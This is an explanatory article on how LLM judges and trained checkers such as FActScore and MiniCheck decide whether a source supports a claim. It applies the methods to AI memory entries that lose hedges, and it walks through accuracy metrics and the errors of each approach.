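# Using LLM judges to check whether a stored memory or a source text supports a fact

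## What it means for a stored memory to support a fact

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) instructed to give a verdict on another text. Developers often use one to check whether a text (the source) supports a statement (the claim). For example, it might check whether an article supports a sentence in its summary, a document supports a chatbot's answer, or a conversation supports the note an AI system made of it. Because a long claim can be partly right, the first step is usually decomposition, in which a model splits the claim into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The judge then checks whether the source supports each fact.

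### How a conversation becomes a memory

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and nothing carries over by itself from one conversation to the next. A memory system therefore saves short statements about the user, called memory entries, in a database and gives the model the relevant ones in later conversations. The memory store is the set of all entries the system holds at a given time.

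*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. After each exchange between user and assistant, a language model reads the two new messages, the ten previous messages and a summary of the whole conversation, and picks out candidate facts. For each candidate, the system finds the ten stored entries closest to it in meaning. The model then chooses one of four operations: add the candidate as a new entry, use it to add detail to an existing entry, delete an existing entry that it contradicts, or change nothing.

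Commercial assistants keep similar notes. During a chat, Claude adds topics to its memory as short files that the user can read, correct or delete, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. ChatGPT's older memory is an explicit list of items, and its newer one is a broader summary that the system keeps updating, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

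Suppose that a user, Priya, tells an assistant that her sister Meena works at the Lyon office, and that someone told her the office might close in June. Afterwards the store holds three entries:

- "Priya's sister is Meena"
- "Meena works at the Lyon office"
- "The Lyon office closes in June"

The entry about the closure has lost the "might" and the "someone told her". *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) describes a memory system as "a compressor with a database attached": developers tune it to save space, save time and find the right entry, and dropping words that do not carry the answer, such as hedges, attributions and dates, helps with all three.

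The loss matters once something acts on the entry. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, gives the example of an agent that hears "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". Its memory system stores as fact that Alice became an administrator on a certain date, and a later step grants her access she never had. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that agents act on a stored memory according to how confidently it is worded, whatever its source. An assistant that helps Priya plan a July visit to her sister's workplace could tell her firmly that the office will be gone.

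A person could catch the mistake by comparing the entry with the conversation, but there are far too many entries to check this way. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on the conversations of 20 simulated users, and each system wrote between 16,000 and 72,000 entries. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* also states that memory entries remain after the user deletes the conversation they came from, and OpenAI gives a similar warning about saved memories. The deleted conversation may have been the only text that could show an entry was wrong, which is a reason to check each entry when the system writes it.

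### Support and truth

A source supports a claim if a reader who had only the source would conclude that the claim is true. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turn this idea into a test. A claim passes if an ordinary hearer would agree with it when "According to the source" is put in front of it. For example, "According to the conversation, Meena works at the Lyon office" passes, but "According to the conversation, the Lyon office closes in June" does not, because a hearer would object that Priya was only passing on a rumour.

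Whether the conversation supports a statement is separate from whether the statement is true. If Meena resigned last week without telling her sister, "Meena works at the Lyon office" is false, but the conversation still supports it. If the company has in fact settled on a June closure, "The Lyon office closes in June" is true, but the conversation still does not support it. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking a text against its source, draws the same strict distinction. It argues that judging truth in the world at large depends on the judge's knowledge and beliefs, whereas agreement with a given text is a better-defined question. Even a perfect check of support will therefore not catch anything Priya herself got wrong.

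The definition doesn't settle every case, because a reader with "only the source" still relies on a language and some knowledge of the world. Priya never said that Meena works in France, yet most readers would conclude it from "Lyon". Rashkin and colleagues give a harder case, in which a source lists the running times of three films and the claim is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. To accept the claim, a reader must add up the times and know that those three films are the trilogy. People differ in what they know, so they will sometimes disagree about whether a source supports a claim, and no checker can agree with all of them.

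Claims also need enough context to have a clear meaning. The memory entry "She works there" doesn't identify the person or the place. The remedy is decontextualisation, which means rewriting a sentence so that a reader can understand it without the text around it ("Meena works at the Lyon office"). A missing date is easier to overlook. Rashkin and colleagues define support for a statement together with a time at which to interpret it. The closure entry has no date, and which June "closes in June" refers to depends on whether it was written in March or October.

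### Entailed, contradicted, neutral

Long before chatbots had memories, researchers in natural language processing studied a relation nearly the same as support, called textual entailment or natural language inference. One text entails another if a person who reads the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. This is a looser standard than logical proof. Entailment also has a direction. For example, "The office closes in June" entails "the office might close in June", but not the reverse.

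Work on entailment normally labels a sentence as entailed, neutral or contradicted. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed photo captions to about 2,500 online workers and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", their sample answers were "There are animals outdoors" (entailed), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradicted). Priya's conversation entails "Priya has a sister", contradicts "Priya is an only child" and is neutral on "Meena is older than Priya". It is also neutral on "The Lyon office closes in June", because her words neither establish the closure nor rule it out.

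Most support checkers merge "contradicted" and "neutral" into a single label, "unsupported". One reason is that the line between them is hard to draw. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, and are neutral if they don't. When they collected five labels for each of some 57,000 pairs, people agreed least on neutral, with a score of 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. We can't tell from these scores alone which label people confused with neutral, but the boat example suggests that it was sometimes contradiction.

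The other reasons for putting contradicted and unmentioned claims under one label are practical. *TRUE* combined eleven datasets with different labelling schemes, all of which could be reduced to two labels. Two labels also suit the most common use of a checker, filtering out text that the source does not support. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small model for checking claims, has no separate class for contradictions because they are rare in its test data. For a memory store, though, merging the labels loses a useful distinction. "Meena works at the Paris office" contradicts what Priya said and needs replacing, while "Meena is older than Priya" may come from another conversation, so the right response is to look for that conversation.

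### Three comparisons

People who say that they have "tested the memory" of an AI system may have compared quite different pairs of texts.

Researchers most often compare the system's answer with a reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct. Someone asks the system where Priya's sister works, it replies "in Lyon", and a judge decides whether this matches the reference, "at the Lyon office". Counting shared words is a poor way to decide. Chhikara and colleagues note that "Alice is born in July" would score well against "Alice was born in March", so they use an LLM judge. The comparison can show that a user would get a wrong answer, but not what caused it. Chen and colleagues observe that the system may have extracted a false entry, failed to update an old one, or held the right entries and answered badly. A system can also give the right answer from a bad entry. Asked in which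 month the Lyon office might close, a system with Priya's store would reply "June" and get full marks.

A tester can instead check whether the store contains the facts it should. Here the store is the source and each expected fact is a claim. No single entry supports the expected fact "Priya's sister works at the Lyon office", but the two entries about Meena together do, so the judge has to read the store as a whole. This comparison reveals omissions but tends to miss overstatements, because an entry that overstates a fact still entails the weaker version. If the expected fact is "The Lyon office might close in June", the entry "The Lyon office closes in June" supports it, and the fact counts as present.

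To catch the overstatement, the tester has to reverse the comparison and check each memory entry against the conversation it came from. The conversation is then the source and the entry is the claim, and "might close" does not support "closes". The same check exposes entries that the system made up. It cannot detect omissions, since an empty store contains nothing that could fail. Kwon argues that an ordinary factuality metric would pass an entry like the one about the closure, because the claim survived and only its uncertainty was lost. The entry fails by the definition of support above, but Kwon's worry is still fair for checkers in practice, because nearly every word of the entry matches what Priya said.

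### Judges, trained checkers and their scores

An LLM judge gets its task from a prompt, so one general model can make all of these comparisons and explain its verdicts. The verdicts can change from one run to the next, which is why Chhikara and colleagues graded every system ten times and reported the average. A trained checker is a model trained only to decide whether a source supports a claim. It returns a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and the claim counts as supported if the score is above a threshold, usually 0.5. It gives no reasons, but it can be very cheap. The best model in *MiniCheck* was nearly as accurate as GPT-4 at less than 1/400 of the cost.

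Verdicts from any judge can be combined into scores. Factual precision is the share of the facts in a text that the source supports. With the conversation as source, Priya's store has a factual precision of two thirds. Coverage is the share of the expected facts that a text or a store contains, and it depends a good deal on how those facts are worded. If the expected facts are "Priya's sister works at the Lyon office" and "Someone told Priya that the Lyon office might close in June", coverage is one half, because nothing in the store indicates that anyone told Priya anything. If the second fact is shortened to "The Lyon office might close in June", coverage is complete, even though the store hasn't changed.

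Either score is easy to improve at the expense of the other. Deleting the closure entry would raise precision to 100%, but Priya would lose all trace of a warning she may have wanted. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *FACTSCORE* that their method of scoring long texts fact by fact measures only precision, so a model that writes fewer facts may get a higher score.

Precision and coverage describe the memory store. Researchers separately test whether the checker used to measure them can be trusted, by comparing its verdicts with people's. Suppose people read 100 memory entries and decide that the source supports 80 of them. Two hypothetical checkers, A and B, then judge the same entries.

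| People's verdict | Entries | A accepts | A rejects | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 80 | 76 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| Unsupported | 20 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 88 | 12 | 80 | 20 |

Checker A agrees with people on 76 + 8 = 84 entries out of 100, but a checker that accepted everything would agree on 80. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of accepting most claims by averaging two rates. "Supported claims kept" is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and "unsupported claims caught" is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. For A, these are 76/80 = 95% and 8/20 = 40%, so its balanced accuracy is 67.5%. A checker that accepted everything would score 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

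Checker B keeps 64 of the 80 supported entries (80%) and catches 4 of the 20 unsupported ones (20%), which also averages to 50%. It is useless as a checker because it accepts four entries in five whether or not the source supports them. Yet its estimate of the store's factual precision is 80%, the same as the human figure, because its 16 wrong rejections cancel its 16 wrong acceptances. Checker A's estimate is further off, at 88%.

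Real judges can also come close to the right overall score while misjudging many individual facts. Human annotators put the factual precision of biographies by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, at 42.5%, and Min and colleagues point out that random verdicts would have given 50%, an error of only 7.5 points. In the same experiments, ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller model did, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts. A method built on the smaller model, which wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts about equally often, came closer to the human figure. *TRUE* measures checkers on individual examples. The older measure, correlation with human scores across whole systems, is little help in deciding whether to keep a particular entry.

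Totals can mislead even a developer who only wants to rank memory systems, because how far a judge's errors cancel out depends on the mix of good and bad entries. Suppose the source supports only 50 of the 100 entries in a worse store, and each judge's acceptance rates for good and bad entries stay the same. A would then accept an average of 47.5 good entries and 30 bad ones, and report a precision of about 78%. B would still report 80%. The true precision is thirty points lower than before, but A's reported figure drops by only about ten points and B's doesn't change.

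## How FActScore splits a text into facts and checks each one

The practice of checking a text one fact at a time comes mostly from FActScore, a method that Min and colleagues published in 2023 to score biographies written by language models. They found that 40% of the sentences in the biographies ChatGPT wrote for their study mixed supported and unsupported facts. Judging one of those sentences as a whole would mean either accepting an unsupported fact or rejecting a supported one.

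### The formula and its assumptions

Let M be the model under test, y a text that M writes in answer to a prompt, and C the source. The score of a single text is its factual precision:

f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that C supports) / (number of atomic facts in y)

The FActScore of M is the average of f(y) over all the prompts that M answers.

Suppose a model writes this about an invented architect: "Clara Whitfield is a Canadian architect, born in Halifax in 1961. She designed the city's Harbour Library, which opened in 1998 and won a national prize."

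| Atomic fact | Her Wikipedia page | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Clara Whitfield is Canadian | Same | Yes |
| Clara Whitfield is an architect | Same | Yes |
| Clara Whitfield was born in Halifax | Same | Yes |
| Clara Whitfield was born in 1961 | Born in 1963 | No |
| Clara Whitfield designed the Harbour Library | Same | Yes |
| The Harbour Library is in Halifax | Same | Yes |
| The Harbour Library opened in 1998 | No opening date | No |
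| The Harbour Library won a national prize | Same | Yes |

The page supports six of the eight facts, so f(y) is 75%. Suppose the same model writes a longer biography of someone else, in which the source supports 20 of 40 facts, and declines to write a third biography. Its FActScore is the average of 75% and 50%, or 62.5%. The average leaves out the refusal, so refusing does not lower the score. It also gives short texts as much weight as long ones, whereas pooling the facts would give 26 out of 48, or 54%.

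The formula depends on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether C supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and C doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold fairly well there. In about 70% of the cases where two of their annotators disagreed about a fact, they did so because the answer was debatable. One such fact was that the actor Chadwick Boseman "was a producer", since he had produced a single music video. Wikipedia also contradicted itself by giving two different starting years for Tim Fischer's term as Australian ambassador to the Holy See. Because all facts have equal weight, the wrong birth year lowers the score of Clara Whitfield's biography as much as the wrong profession would.

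FActScore's assumptions fit conversations less well than encyclopedia pages. If Priya says in March that Meena works in Lyon and in May that Meena has moved to Paris, the source conflicts with itself, and the judge needs the order of the messages to resolve the conflict. Memory entries also differ in importance, since omitting a user's nut allergy does much more harm than omitting their favourite colour.

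### What the human annotators found

Min and colleagues chose 183 people from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, to cover four world regions and five levels of fame. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI (which searches the web before answering) for a biography of each person. InstructGPT then drafted a list of atomic facts for each biography, and human annotators corrected the list. A separate group of freelance fact-checkers compared every fact with English Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Two people labelled each fact in a tenth of the data, and the agreement figures below come from that tenth.

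| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Agreement between annotators | 96% | 90% | 88% |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

All three systems did worse on obscure people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer. Facts near the end of a biography were also less likely to be supported than those near the beginning.

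PerplexityAI's score of 71.5% looks low for a system that could have copied the right Wikipedia page. It is low partly because annotators had a third label, "irrelevant", for facts that had no place in the biography. For example, one text wrongly said that the performer Ylona Garcia had appeared in a programme called *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, which made the fact that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show irrelevant, although it is true. The published scores can be reproduced only if irrelevant facts count as failures. These made up 14.8% of PerplexityAI's facts, often because it had copied search results about something else. Without them, its score would be about 85%, while ChatGPT's would rise only to about 65%.

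### How the automatic version works

At 4 dollars a text, few developers could afford to have people check every new model, so Min and colleagues built an automatic estimator. A program cuts the biography into sentences and gives each one to InstructGPT, together with examples of sentences already broken into facts. These are the same drafts that the annotators had corrected. The annotators had split drafted facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, but Min and colleagues considered the drafts close enough to use as they were. (Later researchers found more serious faults in this step.)

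The program then looks for evidence in a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 April 2023, cut into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each fact, a retriever (a model that ranks passages by how closely they match a query) picks five passages from the page about the biography's subject. The human annotators had more evidence available because they could follow links to any page of Wikipedia.

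The program then gives the judge the five passages, the fact and the question "True or False?" The judge is either ChatGPT or a small version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. If the program can see the judge's probabilities for "True" and "False", it compares them. Otherwise, it searches the reply for one of the two words. Min and colleagues also tried turning each fact into a question and comparing the judge's answer with the expected one, but this worked less well. For example, when asked what Samuel Oboh's job was, the judge answered "Vice President" instead of the expected "Architect", so the comparison failed even though both answers were correct.

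A separate check, called nonparametric probability, hides one token of the fact at a time instead of asking a question. A second model estimates how likely the hidden token is by looking for phrases in a reference text that would fit the gap. If the average probability over all the tokens passes 0.3, the fact counts as supported. The LLaMA judge wrongly accepted the claim that Oboh is Nigerian even when it was given passages, which Min and colleagues attribute to an association between his name and Nigeria. The token check rejected the claim because the text described him as a Canadian architect.

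The last variant is an ensemble, which accepts a fact only if the judge and the token check both accept it, so it never accepts more facts than either does alone.

Min and colleagues released the estimator as a software package and said it costs about $1 per 100 sentences to run. The package accepts other sources in place of Wikipedia, so a developer could load a set of conversations. By default, it lowers the score of any text with fewer than ten facts, which would distort the results for memory entries because most have one or two. The developer would need to switch this penalty off.

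### How close the totals come

Min and colleagues ran each variant on the biographies that people had already scored. The table shows how many percentage points each estimate was above (+) or below (−) the human score.

| Method | InstructGPT (42.5%) | ChatGPT (58.3%) | PerplexityAI (71.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | +57.5 | +41.7 | +28.5 |
| Random verdicts | +7.5 | −8.3 | −21.5 |
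| Token check alone | +14.8 | +13.7 | +1.4 |
| LLaMA, no passages | +7.1 | −7.8 | −34.7 |
| LLaMA, passages | +14.1 | +17.1 | +0.1 |
| LLaMA, passages and token check | −1.4 | +0.4 | −9.9 |
| ChatGPT, no passages | +39.6 | +31.7 | +3.3 |
| ChatGPT, passages | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.8 |
| ChatGPT, passages and token check | −5.2 | −4.7 | −8.7 |

The error rate of less than 2% reported in the paper's abstract is true only if one picks the best variant separately for each model judged. No single variant stays under 2 points on all three models. The LLaMA ensemble's score is within 2 points of the human score on InstructGPT and ChatGPT but 9.9 points too low on PerplexityAI. ChatGPT with passages is very accurate on PerplexityAI but 5 to 7 points too high on the other two. Averaged over the three models, the LLaMA ensemble misses by 3.9 points and ChatGPT with passages by 4.2. A developer would need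 a new model's human score to know which variant to trust for it, but the estimator was supposed to replace that score.

Min and colleagues recommend running both variants and reporting the correlation between their scores. They found a correlation of 0.99 across twelve models, but the two variants can still give the same model different scores. On a new set of 500 people, GPT-4 scored 73.1% with ChatGPT as judge and 59.9% with the LLaMA ensemble. GPT-4 also scored slightly higher than ChatGPT with one variant and slightly lower with the other.

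The automatic checkers also understate differences between models. In the human labels, PerplexityAI scored 29 points higher than InstructGPT. The gap was 20.5 points with the LLaMA ensemble, 24.7 with ChatGPT with passages, and also below 29 with every other variant in the table. Checkers A and B in the previous section showed the same effect. FActScore is therefore more useful for ranking models that differ widely than for measuring how far apart they are.

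There is less evidence outside biographies. In a small trial with ten ChatGPT summaries of research papers, the estimator's score was 73.6%, compared with 66.2% from people.

### How good the single verdicts are

A judge whose verdicts on individual facts are much less accurate than another's can still come closer to the true number of supported facts. For example, two judges might check the same 200 facts, of which the source supports 120.

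| | Lenient judge | Balanced judge |
|---|---|---|
| Supported facts wrongly rejected (of 120) | 4 | 24 |
| Unsupported facts wrongly accepted (of 80) | 20 | 24 |
| Facts accepted in total | 136 | 120 |
| Estimated precision (true value 60%) | 68% | 60% |
| Wrong verdicts | 24 | 48 |

The balanced judge makes twice as many mistakes as the lenient one, but they cancel out in its total, as checker B's did. Most of the lenient judge's mistakes raise its total, so it ends up too high.

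To score single verdicts, Min and colleagues used F1, a measure of how well a judge finds the unsupported facts. It combines the share of rejected facts that really are unsupported with the share of unsupported facts that the judge rejects:

F1 = 2 × (correct rejections) / (all rejections + all unsupported facts)

Of the lenient judge's 64 rejections, 60 are correct, so its F1 is 120/144, or 83%. Of the balanced judge's 80 rejections, 56 are correct, so its F1 is 112/160, or 70%. These invented judges are similar to the real ones. On ChatGPT's biographies, ChatGPT as judge overestimated the total by 6.8 points and had an F1 of 80.2, while the LLaMA ensemble was off by 0.4 points and had an F1 of 70.5.

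| F1 for unsupported facts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 40.0 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA, passages | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA, passages and token check | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT, passages | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| ChatGPT, passages and token check | 86.6 | 77.8 | 60.8 |

The judges produced these scores using facts that people had corrected, so bad splitting can't explain the errors. The first row is a necessary baseline because rejecting every fact already scores 71.4 when more than half of them are unsupported.

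The LLaMA judge's results on PerplexityAI show that a judge can get the total nearly right while misjudging many individual facts. Its total was off by 0.1 points, the smallest error in the results, but its F1 was 51.1. Since the total was nearly right, the judge must have rejected about as many facts as were unsupported. An F1 of 51.1 then means that roughly half its rejections were mistakes and that it missed roughly half the unsupported facts. Anyone who used it to decide which memory entries to delete would delete many supported entries and keep many unsupported ones.

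All the judges had their lowest F1 on PerplexityAI, whose texts contained the fewest unsupported facts. Newer models produce even fewer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write about the same 183 people and found support for 90% to 95% of its facts, depending on the requested length. They used their own checking method with access to the web, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2023. Still, judging InstructGPT's error-filled biographies is easier than finding a few unsupported facts in a mostly well-supported text.

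### Where the wrong verdicts come from

Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by their most accurate judge, ChatGPT given five passages. In 70% of the mistakes, the passages contained no direct evidence either way. Checking that an actor was not in a certain film, for example, may require reading the whole page. In another 17%, irrelevant passages led the judge to a wrong answer, and it answered correctly when given only the relevant passage. Only one mistake (3%) came from simply misreading the relevant passage.

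Under the definition of support, a fact should be rejected if the passages contain no evidence for it. ChatGPT tended to accept unsupported facts, which suggests that it often answered "True" without such evidence, perhaps based on its training data or how plausible the fact sounded. With no passages at all, it accepted so many of InstructGPT's facts that the estimated score was 82.1%, nearly twice the score from human annotation. When a memory is checked against a short conversation, the whole conversation fits into the prompt, which removes retrieval, the most common cause of error in this sample. A history of several months would bring the retrieval problem back.

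The choice of source matters at least as much as the choice of judge. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 facts about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, and found evidence for three. Later work suggests that a limited source causes more errors than this. Zhao and colleagues asked three annotators with full internet access to label 786 facts from biographies, and automatic FActScore matched the majority label for only 70% of them. They attribute the mismatch mainly to checking facts against a single Wikipedia page. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's page doesn't include this, but the film's page does. When Zhao and colleagues added a web search for facts that Wikipedia didn't support, agreement rose to 89%.

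If Flaherty's page is the source, "unsupported" is the correct verdict on the director, so that 70% is not quite a measure of bad judging. The annotators were answering a question closer to "is it true?" Two factual precision scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same source. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) checked one set of biographies against web search results and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. Switching to Wikipedia lowered precision by about twenty points and changed the ranking of the systems being compared.

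### Replacing the original models

FActScore originally used InstructGPT, which OpenAI has retired, and the first LLaMA, which is hard to obtain. Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt the method in *OpenFActScore* so that it can run on any model from Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models. They tried it with Gemma, Llama 3.1, Qwen and Olmo.

Gemma and Olmo split texts into facts that were closest to the human-corrected ones, with similarity scores of 0.867 and 0.864 out of 1. Qwen scored 0.619, partly because it wrote out its reasoning along with the facts. The measure paired each generated fact with the most similar human-corrected fact, so it would not have detected facts that a splitter left out.

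As checkers, the four models differed much more. The table again shows points above or below the human score, and the last column adds up the errors regardless of sign. (Lage and Ostermann's commentary describes some of the errors as pointing the other way; the signs here follow from the scores they report.)

| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +6.3 | +1.7 | −4.2 | 12.2 |
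| Llama 3.1 | +2.8 | −1.6 | −9.0 | 13.4 |
| Qwen | +0.3 | −8.6 | −18.9 | 27.8 |
| Olmo | +24.6 | +20.1 | +10.9 | 55.6 |

Gemma's total error of 12.2 is about the same as those of the original estimators, which were 11.7 for the LLaMA ensemble and 12.7 for ChatGPT with passages. Olmo split texts nearly as well as Gemma but was by far the worst checker, so a model's skill at splitting doesn't predict how well it checks facts. Lage and Ostermann report only totals for the checking step. Based on the original judges' F1 scores, Gemma's individual verdicts could be much better or much worse than 12.2 suggests.

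Lage and Ostermann chose Olmo for splitting, because its training data is public, and Gemma for checking. This pair ranked ten models almost exactly as the original estimators had, with correlations above 0.99, but its scores were lower throughout. GPT-4 scored 50.1%, compared with 73.1% or 59.9% with the original estimators on the same texts. Olmo's splitting may account for some of the drop, since Gemma's totals had been close to the human ones when it judged facts that people had corrected, but Lage and Ostermann did not test this.

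Researchers continue to change FActScore's components. *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation* (2026) uses small versions of Olmo and Gemma, as Lage and Ostermann suggest, and gives a score of zero when a text is so garbled that Olmo can't extract any facts. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) uses one newer model for both steps and its own collection of pages as the source. Both call the result a factuality score based on FActScore, but a text that scores 60% with one method could easily score 45% or 70% with the other.

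### Newer judges on the same task

The closest thing to a 2026 replication is *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026). It compares the human scores for the 157 biographies that ChatGPT wrote for the 2023 study with scores from five recent open models, the largest with 744 billion parameters. The text was split in three different ways, none of them FActScore's own. Correlation with the human scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.91, and the estimate for a single biography was off by 8 to 10 points on average.

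This error can't be compared with the "less than 2%" of 2023, because that figure was for an average over many biographies, where overestimates and underestimates offset each other. Some of this error also arises because the human scores were based on one list of facts and the new methods' scores on another. Even so, a current model's score for one text is only a rough estimate.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, ran the FActScore procedure with GPT-4.1 as the model and web search as the source. It accepted 57% of the claims that people had labelled unsupported in one test set and 47% in another. The 47% needs some caution because it covers only the extracted claims that matched ones people had labelled, and many did not match. But Min and colleagues had also seen ChatGPT err towards accepting unsupported claims three years earlier.

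The errors can also go the other way. Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that extracts only claims that evidence could settle and checks them against web search results. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its totals were probably too low. The two researchers agreed on 78% of the claims, well below the 88% to 96% in the 2023 study. FActScore's assumption that support is beyond dispute was easier to defend for biographies checked against Wikipedia.

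## How MiniCheck trains a small model to check claims

Verifying a text one fact at a time takes many checks. The biographies in the FActScore study averaged 26 to 41 facts, and FActScore compares each fact with five passages. *MiniCheck* counts each pairing of a fact with a passage as one check, so a text of 110 to 150 words needs 130 to 205 checks. FActScore makes fewer calls because it puts all five passages into one prompt, but the judge still has to process every passage. Checking with a large model can make an answer cost about ten times as much.

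MiniCheck is a family of three trained checkers released in 2024. Its main innovation was its training data, which was written with GPT-4's help and targeted two faults in earlier trained checkers.

### Earlier trained checkers

Entailment models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, and they do badly when given a whole document. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a model assigned a probability of 0.91 to a document entailing a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence. The paper's method compares every summary sentence with every document sentence, keeps the best score for each summary sentence and averages those scores. In the example, the best scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the unsupported sentence was easy to identify, and the average was 0.67.

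Another approach, *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021), checks a summary by asking questions. It picks a phrase from the summary, generates a question that the phrase answers, finds an answer to the same question in the source, and compares the two answers. If the summary says that the Knicks beat the Bucks but the source says they beat the Rockets, the question "Who did the Knicks beat?" gets two different answers.

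AlignScore, the best trained checker before MiniCheck, went back to comparing texts directly but used longer pieces. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) explains that AlignScore learned from seven kinds of task, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase. Its training set had 4.7 million examples. To check a claim, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each sentence of the claim against every chunk, and keeps the highest score for each sentence.

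The MiniCheck paper argues that these checkers often miss one wrong fact among several right ones, and that they struggle to combine information from different sentences. It illustrates both faults with an interview about flight delays. One speaker reports that airlines consider weather and labour problems to be outside their control. Another speaker, an expert, accepts the excuse about weather but not the one about labour. A model wrote in its summary that airlines blame both factors "but experts disagree". Of the four facts in that summary, only the claim that experts disagree about the weather is wrong. To notice this, a checker has to consider all four facts and combine what the two speakers said.

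SummaC's design illustrates the second fault. Suppose Priya writes "My sister is called Meena" in one message and "Meena works at the Lyon office" in another. Together the messages support the claim "Priya's sister works at the Lyon office", but neither entails it alone, so the best score for any single sentence may be low.

### From a claim to a document

Existing entailment datasets had few examples this complicated, and the human-labelled sets of real errors were mostly reserved for testing, so the developers made their own examples in two ways. The claim-to-document method starts with a human-written claim and builds a document around it. The developers used about 400 claims from Wikipedia, but the example here is "Meena works at the Lyon office, which might close in June".

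GPT-3.5 first splits the claim into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 then writes two sentences that must support it together but not separately.

| Atomic fact | One sentence | The other sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Meena works at the Lyon office | Meena works in the same office as Jules | Jules works at the Lyon office |
| The Lyon office might close in June | The company might close its smallest office in June | The Lyon office is the company's smallest |

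Next, GPT-4 writes a short news article that includes all four sentences in its own words. The prompt includes an instruction not to state any conclusions, because the example would be too easy if GPT-4 wrote where Meena works. A reader has to combine the sentences to see that the article supports the claim.

To get an article that does not support the claim, the program leaves out one of the four sentences and has GPT-4 write a new article from the other three. Without "Jules works at the Lyon office", a reader can't tell where Meena works. Sometimes the remaining text supports the fact anyway, so GPT-4 checks for this by reading only the remaining sentence of the pair and the other facts in the claim, since it judges short texts more reliably than whole articles. The check removed 53% of the incomplete articles.

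Finally, the program pairs the articles with the whole claim and with each part of it.

| Article | Whole claim | "Meena works at the Lyon office" | "The Lyon office might close in June" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Without "Jules works at the Lyon office" | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |
| Without "The Lyon office is the company's smallest" | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |

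Leaving out each of the four sentences in turn could produce 15 examples from this one claim, seven supported and eight unsupported. The same claim therefore appears with both labels next to nearly identical articles. To label these examples correctly, a model has to detect when an article lacks information the claim depends on, because the claim's plausibility and the words it shares with the article are not enough to tell them apart.

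Checking the real examples sometimes requires arithmetic as well. One claim is that a stadium in Tijuana holds 3,000 people. The matching article says only that the stadium used to hold 1,500 and that a renovation doubled its capacity.

### From a document to a claim

The document-to-claim method starts with real text because articles that GPT-4 writes on request don't look much like real ones. The developers collected about 300 news articles and split each into three chunks. GPT-4 summarised each chunk in a sentence of at most 15 words. The developers assumed that each chunk supported its summary, because models rarely make mistakes when they summarise such short texts.

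The program then splits the summary into facts and deletes the chunk's sentences one at a time. After each deletion, GPT-4 judges whether the remaining text still supports each fact. For example, according to one summary, delayed film releases could cost cinemas $500 million. One sentence in the chunk gives a loss of perhaps $400 million for three big films, and another gives at least $100 million for several smaller ones, so a reader needs both sentences to reach the total.

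The program also compares each summary with the other two chunks of the same article. News articles often repeat their main points in different words, so another chunk may support part of the summary less directly, which makes a harder example.

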